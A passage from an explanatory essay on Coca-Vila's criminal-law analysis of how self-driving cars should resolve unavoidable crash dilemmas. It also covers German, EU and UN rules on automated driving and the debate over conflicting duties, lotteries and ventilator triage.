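Coca-Vila sets the limit low. He says the car may not change lanes if the protected rider would suffer even a broken bone, so the other rider dies. Yet a life seems vastly more important than a broken wrist. He rejected the stricter approach because it left a careless person to die, but his threshold does the same in almost any realistic case, since a programmer can hardly be confident that a car hitting a motorcyclist on a motorway won't break a bone. Probability is also one of his three factors, so the programmer would need to know how likely a fracture must be to rule out the lane change,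 which Coca-Vila doesn't specify.

A more generous limit would still put the rider without a helmet at some disadvantage, as Coca-Vila could insist it must. The car could change lanes if doing so would give the protected rider a simple fracture, but stay in its lane if the injury would mean months in hospital. The careless rider would still have a weaker claim than someone who had taken every precaution, but would not have to die to spare someone else a broken wrist.

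The engineer Noah Goodall warned in 2014 that if cars aimed at riders who wore helmets, people might be better off without one. Coca-Vila makes three replies to this worry about incentives. Riding without a helmet would remain illegal and punishable. The injured rider could claim compensation from the rider who benefited. And the unprotected rider could not count on being saved, because the car could not swerve toward the helmeted rider if that would cause even a broken bone.

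The legal penalty is a good reply only where helmets are compulsory, which is not everywhere. Compensation depends on the other rider's ability to pay. The broken-bone limit does reduce the incentive, but largely by making rescue too rare. A better reply would be that hardly anyone would leave a helmet at home because of this dilemma, since it will almost never occur and a helmet helps in every kind of crash. None of these replies removes the unfairness of hitting the careful rider for being careful, though compensation partly makes up for it.

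### German guidelines and the law since 2017

A few months after Coca-Vila's article appeared online, an ethics commission set up by the German transport ministry published rules for automated driving. Eric Hilgendorf, whom Coca-Vila had cited as a supporter of the lesser evil, chaired its working group on unavoidable harm. The commission nevertheless adopted a ban much like Coca-Vila's ban on ranking. Under its rules, a car in an unavoidable accident may not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

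The commission was less clear about whether the number of victims matters. Its rules forbid offsetting victims against one another, but say that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The members considered the argument that such programming is in everybody's interest if it lowers the risk equally for all and nobody knows who the victims will be, but they did not accept that this makes it permissible to sacrifice one person for several. They openly disagreed about cases in which several lives are already in immediate danger. They thought that saving as many as possible might be allowed in those cases, whereas Coca-Vila's ban has no such exception.

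The commission also held that people who take part in creating traffic risks must not sacrifice those who are uninvolved. This rule protects the pedestrian on the pavement, as Coca-Vila's does. It may not protect the elderly cyclist, because the commission seems to count every road user as involved, whereas Coca-Vila considers who caused the particular danger. The commission also thought that genuine choices between one life and another depend on the situation, and that nobody can program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.

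Germany's Autonomous Driving Act of 2021 adopted only some of this. Cars must have a system that avoids and reduces harm and gives human life the highest priority. If harm to one life or another is unavoidable, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics. So the Act includes the ban on ranking lives but not the ban on offsetting them, and it doesn't require cars to save the larger number. A 2022 decree added that cars may not put their occupants' lives ahead of other people's. These provisions don't mention fault. Running into the road is conduct rather than a personal characteristic, so a manufacturer could probably follow Coca-Vila in the second dilemma. Another manufacturer could probably program its cars to hit the cyclist and say that this reduced harm.

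The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, also forbids weighting by personal characteristics and putting people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. It adds that the car's strategy should take account of road users' vulnerability. This fits Coca-Vila's view that frailty matters as a risk but not as a measure of worth, although a manufacturer may struggle to allow for an old person's frailty without using age. This requirement also seems to favour the rider without a helmet, with no exception for broken bones.

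The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change the points on unavoidable harm. Its main purpose was to allow large-scale use of automated valet parking, where cars drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid hitting anyone in their path.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The main text is UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules. Manufacturers must show through simulations, track tests and road trials that their systems can handle the whole driving task and obey traffic rules (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*). The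 regulation is likely to change soon, because the UN working group plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Whether the law should count lives

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair want legislators to settle how the number of lives at stake should count. In their 2025 book *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, they argue that a car may change course to save the larger group, but may not use a person to stop another car. Their approach would probably have the car hit the elderly cyclist. They rely partly on public opinion, citing a survey by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray. They say 81.6 per cent of people in the survey wanted to save as many lives as possible, even when they could choose equal treatment instead.

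In *Enter Technico*, a review of the book, Hölzer (2025) points out that Paulo and Kirchmair seem to have swapped the figures. According to the survey's supplementary data, 81.6 per cent chose equal treatment and 17.9 per cent wanted to save more lives. If so, far fewer people want to save the greater number than Paulo and Kirchmair believe. This doesn't show that people agree with Coca-Vila, because "equal treatment" meant refusing to favour either side, and he favours the side that is not at fault.

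Hölzer also says that current systems can't always tell how many people are in front of them. This is a problem for rules that count lives, which Coca-Vila's doesn't, but judging who is at fault is presumably even harder. Hölzer would make cars brake by default in a crash rather than swerve. In the second dilemma, the car would brake in its lane and hit the young adults more slowly, which is roughly Coca-Vila's answer but doesn't require deciding who is at fault. In the fifth, it would brake behind the rider without a helmet and, if it couldn't slow down enough, kill a person whom Coca-Vila would save even if that caused a few bruises.

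## When two people have equal claims to be saved

In Coca-Vila's fourth dilemma, the two potential victims are equally at fault. A pedestrian carelessly steps in front of a self-driving car while a motorcyclist is following the car too closely. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will hit its rear window and die, but if it doesn't, it will kill the pedestrian. The German criminal lawyer Harro Otto devised the original case, which had a human driver, in the 1970s to challenge the view that a duty to refrain takes priority over a duty to act.

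### Whether refraining comes before acting

Most German criminal lawyers, and many Spanish ones, give prohibitions priority over mandates. If the interests are equal, they say, a person must obey the prohibition. Someone may breach a prohibition to carry out a mandate only if this saves a substantially weightier interest, as in aggressive necessity. A father may therefore steal a small boat to reach his drowning son, but he may not seriously injure a third person to get there. Nor may a surgeon take a kidney from someone in the waiting room to save the patient on the operating table.

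In his 2017 Spanish article on conflicting duties, Coca-Vila reports two arguments for giving prohibitions priority over mandates. The first is that prohibitions are the basic kind of duty in a liberal legal order, whereas mandates rest on solidarity and are exceptional. The second is that the law protects the existing state of affairs, so people without a good reason to act should let events take their course instead of "playing God".

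The rule gives a strange result in Otto's case. Braking is an act that would kill the motorcyclist, and the interests are equal, so the car would have to keep going and run over the pedestrian. If it braked, the programmer or user would commit an unlawful homicide, even though drivers should normally brake for people in the road.

Defenders of the priority avoid this result by redescribing the duties. Bott replaces the prohibition on killing the motorcyclist with a mandate to maintain speed, while Neumann treats the mandate to brake as a prohibition. Either way, the two duties have the same form, so the priority doesn't apply and the driver may choose. Coca-Vila objects that this avoids the main question of why people may sometimes save one person through an act that kills another. It also makes the priority too easy to escape. The surgeon could also say that he faces two prohibitions, one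 on killing the person in the waiting room and one on letting his patient die.

Coca-Vila entirely rejects the idea that duties to refrain take priority over duties to act. A mother who starves her child is as guilty as one who strangles it, so the law can't regard duties to act as generally weaker. The example casts doubt on the majority view, which gives refraining priority even over a parent's duty to act. It doesn't show that all duties to act are as strong as prohibitions, since a stranger who failed to feed the child would normally commit a much less serious offence.

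Coca-Vila adds that rewording can turn any mandate into a prohibition, and the reverse. This is less persuasive, because rewording a duty doesn't change whether somebody has to move. It also sounds like the manoeuvre he has just criticised. He can reply that the ease of rewording is a reason not to let anything depend on whether a duty is worded as a mandate or a prohibition.

His best argument concerns aggressive necessity. Proponents of the majority view take its strict test as evidence that the law restricts harmful acts more tightly than omissions. Coca-Vila thinks the test protects the autonomy of uninvolved people, and he points out that it also applies to omissions. A lifeguard may abandon a bather only to protect something substantially more important, even if abandoning the bather means staying in a chair.

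Coca-Vila stresses that the argument from liberalism also rests on confusing the basis of a duty with its form. The duty to brake is a mandate, but its basis is presumably negative, because whoever is responsible for a moving car must stop it from harming others. The duty not to kill the motorcyclist has the same basis. So the pedestrian isn't asking for help out of solidarity, and it doesn't matter here that duties of solidarity are exceptional.

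### What ranks duties instead

Coca-Vila first compares how responsible each person is for the danger. Suppose a driver ignores his passenger's protests and keeps speeding until he crashes. Both are badly hurt, and a doctor can treat only one of them in time. The doctor should treat the passenger, because the driver caused the emergency.

If this doesn't settle the matter, he asks whether both people are default bearers of the danger. The person in the waiting room has nothing to do with the other patient's kidney disease, so he has the better claim, even though both lives are at stake. This explains why the surgeon may not operate, without assuming that duties to refrain generally take priority over duties to act. Two drowning children are both default bearers, so their claims are equal. If the law left each child to bear its own misfortune, their father would be allowed to let both drown.

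The agent's connection with each person is only a "tie-breaker rule", as the journal's abstract for Coca Vila's article puts it. To compare these connections, Coca Vila sorts duties into three classes by how far they arise from the agent's own free conduct:

- **Full responsibility.** This class includes the duty not to injure others actively, but also a parent's duty to rescue a child and the duty of someone who has taken on a rescue.
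- **Preferential responsibility.** An example is the duty to help a person whom one has endangered by accident.
- **Minimal responsibility.** The main example is every citizen's duty to help a stranger in distress.

The first class contains both prohibitions and mandates. The duties in the last class are weak because people have them without having done much to take them on, not because they require a rescue.

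Coca-Vila argues that a father must save his own child before a stranger if both are in danger by accident. But if the child is to blame for the stranger's danger, the father must save the stranger, because the comparison between the two people in danger comes before his duty to his child. Coca-Vila accepts that the law may excuse a father who can't bring himself to do this.

Small differences between the interests don't count. A father may save either a bicycle worth €2,000 or one worth €1,975. According to Cuello Contreras's summary of the 2016 book, the same rule lets a doctor help either a patient in danger of death or one facing serious injury from a haemorrhage. A crash algorithm based on this rule might have to choose at random between killing one person and severely injuring another, which would be much harder to defend than a random choice between two deaths.

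### One danger and two default bearers

In Otto's case, Coca-Vila assumes that the pedestrian and the motorcyclist are equally responsible, so fault gives no reason to favor either of them. Both stand to lose their lives, so neither can invoke aggressive necessity. The car also has no closer connection with one than with the other.

It is also unclear which of them should bear the danger by default. Coca-Vila thinks it would be arbitrary to decide the case on the ground that the pedestrian will die if the car does nothing. He says that the danger to each can't be understood without the danger to the other, since the car could brake if the motorcyclist weren't there and would have no reason to brake if the pedestrian weren't there. Both therefore bear the danger by default, and they form a community of danger, a group of people who share one danger so that some can be saved only at the expense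 of others.

In Otto's case, one person will survive whatever the car does, which makes it different from the cases lawyers usually have in mind. In one of Coca-Vila's examples of the usual kind, a hot-air balloon will crash and kill everyone aboard unless the captain throws two people overboard to save the other ten.

This difference weakens his explanation of why the loser must accept the outcome. Coca-Vila argues that both people want at least one of them to survive, and that each has a chance of rescue only if the loser may not obstruct the other's rescue. He compares this with general average, the maritime rule under which owners share the loss when a captain sacrifices some property to save the rest. The argument works for two drowning children, who would both die without their father, but it works less well for the motorcyclist, who is in danger only if the car brakes. Coca-Vila could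 say that road users accept such risks before they know who will be in danger, but he resists a similar argument when others use it to defend saving the greater number.

His test for the default bearer also seems to favour the pedestrian. In the emergency-lane case, he discounts lawful moves that people could foresee. Braking for someone in the road is highly foreseeable, and drivers must keep a safe distance because the vehicle in front may brake suddenly. On this reasoning, the danger would fall on the motorcyclist from the start, and the car would have to brake. Coca-Vila doesn't explain why an emergency lane should affect who bears a danger but the rule on following distance should not.

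The result also depends on the assumption that the pedestrian and the motorcyclist are equally at fault. If the motorcyclist had kept the proper distance and would still die, only the pedestrian would be at fault, and the car would presumably have to keep going. If the pedestrian had the right of way, the car would have to brake. Coca-Vila treats responsibility as a matter of degree, so exactly equal fault should be rare, and he offers no way to measure fault in his article on cars.

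### The alternative duty and the dispute with Verde

Coca-Vila calls the duty to satisfy either of two equal grounds of obligation an alternative duty. In Otto's case, both braking and not braking satisfy this duty, so it rules out almost nothing except a botched manoeuvre that would kill both people. It doesn't determine which of them the programmer should save.

Alejandra Verde, who holds that real duties can collide, pointed out in her review of the 2016 book that legal systems have special rules for resolving such conflicts. She also worried that speaking of mere grounds of obligation would let the agent, rather than the law, determine the duty.

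Coca Vila (2018), in *Réplica a “¿Disolución de colisiones de deberes jurídicos?”, por Alejandra Verde*, replied that a ground of obligation is not the agent's private motive, and that the law compares the grounds and then imposes a duty. He uses "duty" only for the final, binding result, whereas Verde also uses it for provisional demands. He therefore thinks they disagree mainly about terminology. For crash algorithms this seems right, because the programmer would receive the same instruction on either view.

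They also disagree about whether fulfilling one duty justifies breaching the other or the breach never meets the definition of an offence. Coca-Vila prefers the second view but admits that his argument for it is weak, because the argument concerns only the clearest way to present the law.

### Choosing at random

Since both outcomes are lawful, the programmer or user could decide in advance whom the car will save. Coca-Vila wants the car to choose at random instead. He acknowledges the objection that law and justice are too serious to leave to chance, but answers that randomness is the best method when there is no reason to prefer either side and the car can't avoid choosing.

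A lottery respects equality, and Coca-Vila thinks any rational person could accept it as a way of defending their own interests. It also prevents a programmer or user from acting on racist or sexist preferences. A car always has time to draw lots in an emergency, though people often don't. The car also carries out the result automatically, so nobody can manipulate the draw or ignore its outcome.

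The lottery becomes more controversial when the groups differ in size. Suppose the car can save either two pedestrians or one motorcyclist. Coca-Vila rejects a weighted lottery that would give the pedestrians a two-thirds chance of survival, and cites the philosophers John Broome and Jens Timmermann as disagreeing with him. Such a lottery could give each of the three people a ticket and save both pedestrians if either of their tickets is drawn. Coca-Vila objects that nobody could explain to the motorcyclist why being alone should mean worse odds. He sides with John Taurek, who would give everyone an equal chance.

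The table compares the two lotteries with a rule that always saves the larger group.

| Rule | Motorcyclist's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Average number of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always save the two pedestrians | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One ticket per person | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1.5 |

Both lotteries treat people equally in some sense. The coin gives everyone the same chance of survival, whereas the tickets give everyone the same influence on the draw. A defender of the tickets can tell the motorcyclist that he received one ticket like everybody else and that the pedestrians were lucky to be standing together. Coca-Vila can answer that a fair coin would have given all three the same chance. But the coin leads to many more deaths when one group is much larger than the other. With ten people against one, an average of 5.5 people die with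 the coin and about 1.8 with the tickets.

### Why a car should toss a coin when a person need not

Coca-Vila does not require human beings to draw lots. In the 2016 book, as Cuello Contreras summarises it, the person obliged makes the choice, and the law makes no further demands on how they make it. Coca-Vila repeats this in his Spanish article and says it holds even if the person's criterion is racist or eugenic, however immoral that may be. Yet he finds it unacceptable for the law to admit cars that would kill somebody for being an immigrant. Both articles date from 2017, so he probably hadn't changed his mind between them.

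Part of the explanation may be that the articles address different questions. The Spanish article is about whether someone who has saved one of two people has committed an offence, while the article on cars is about how lawmakers should want a car to behave. A programmer who made every car brake in Otto's case might therefore violate the design standard without committing homicide.

There are also practical reasons for treating cars differently. A father makes one choice under pressure, and a court can hardly know why he swam left. A programmer's preference would apply in every similar crash, and an inspector could find it in the code. But if these reasons are good, they should cover any institution that sets rules in advance. A hospital with two equally urgent patients and one free bed might also have time to draw lots, and it too could adopt a discriminatory policy.

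They also don't show that a lottery is better than a fixed public rule. If every car always braked for people in the road, no programmer could discriminate in a particular crash, and motorcyclists would know to keep their distance. Motorcyclists would bear more of the danger under this rule, which Coca-Vila could call unequal. But he relies heavily on predictable conduct elsewhere, and a lottery deliberately makes the car unpredictable.

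### Cuello Contreras's defence of the traditional rules

Cuello Contreras thinks the traditional approach handles Otto's case just as well. Chance has already put both victims in danger, so the driver may save either, and the one who isn't saved must accept the result. He sees no contradiction in admitting that one of the conflicting duties is a duty to refrain. If he is right, the majority view doesn't require the car to run over the pedestrian, and Otto's case is weaker evidence against that view. But his explanation relies on both people already being involved in the danger, which is very close to Coca-Vila's idea of two default bearers.

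Outside such cases, Cuello Contreras defends the priority of refraining by noting that even Coca-Vila doesn't require a father to kill a third person to save his young child. Cuello Contreras takes this to show that demanding an act under threat of punishment is much more drastic than demanding that someone refrain. Coca-Vila could instead explain it by the fact that the child is in danger and the third person is not. The two explanations lead to different results when both people are default bearers and the agent has a stronger duty to one of them. Coca-Vila's ranking could then require an act that kills the other person, whereas Cuello Contreras would at most permit it.

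Coca-Vila and Cuello Contreras also disagree about how much freedom the agent should have. Cuello Contreras compares a person facing a conflict of duties to a miniature legislator who must weigh the interests within legal guidelines. He would allow a father to save a stranger instead of his own child. Coca-Vila considers this unlawful, but would greatly reduce the punishment because the father fulfilled one of the two demands. Cuello Contreras's view is kinder to people in terrible situations but less useful for crash algorithms, because it permits several answers and the programmer still has to pick one.

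### Disconnecting a patient from a ventilator

A case from the Covid-19 pandemic tests whether Coca-Vila can avoid giving duties to refrain priority over duties to act. A doctor has one ventilator, which is keeping a patient alive, and a second patient arrives with better prospects. In his 2021 article on triage, Coca-Vila denies that the doctor may disconnect the first patient to save the second. This looks like the traditional rule against killing one person to rescue another. If duties to act and duties to refrain have the same rank, it is not obvious why the doctor can't choose between the patients.

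If both patients had arrived together and neither was yet on the ventilator, both would have been default bearers with equal claims. The doctor could have connected either of them, even if one had better prospects, because Coca-Vila refuses to rank lives. This changes once the first patient is on the ventilator, provided the treatment is still medically appropriate. Coca-Vila insists on the ban on killing an innocent person who is not involved in the emergency. The natural way to fit this with his earlier work is to say that the newcomer now bears the danger of having no ventilator, which puts the first patient in the same position as the person in the surgeon's waiting room.

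This explanation doesn't depend on the difference between acting and refraining. Suppose the ventilator switched itself off every morning unless the doctor pressed a button. Deliberately not pressing it, in order to free the machine, would be an omission, but on Coca-Vila's principles it should be as unlawful as pulling out the plug, because the first patient would have the same claim to continued treatment.

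It is harder to see why the first patient counts as uninvolved. He is seriously ill too. The newcomer is in danger because the first patient is using the ventilator they both need, and the first patient risks disconnection only because the newcomer has arrived. The same kind of mutual dependence made the pedestrian and the motorcyclist a community of danger. To distinguish the cases, Coca-Vila has to say that the earlier allocation gave the first patient a right to the machine. This reading fits the article's section heading against making patients' expectations of rescue precarious. But if an existing allocation can determine who bears a danger in a hospital, the rule on following distance should be able to do the same on the road, and the car should brake for the pedestrian.
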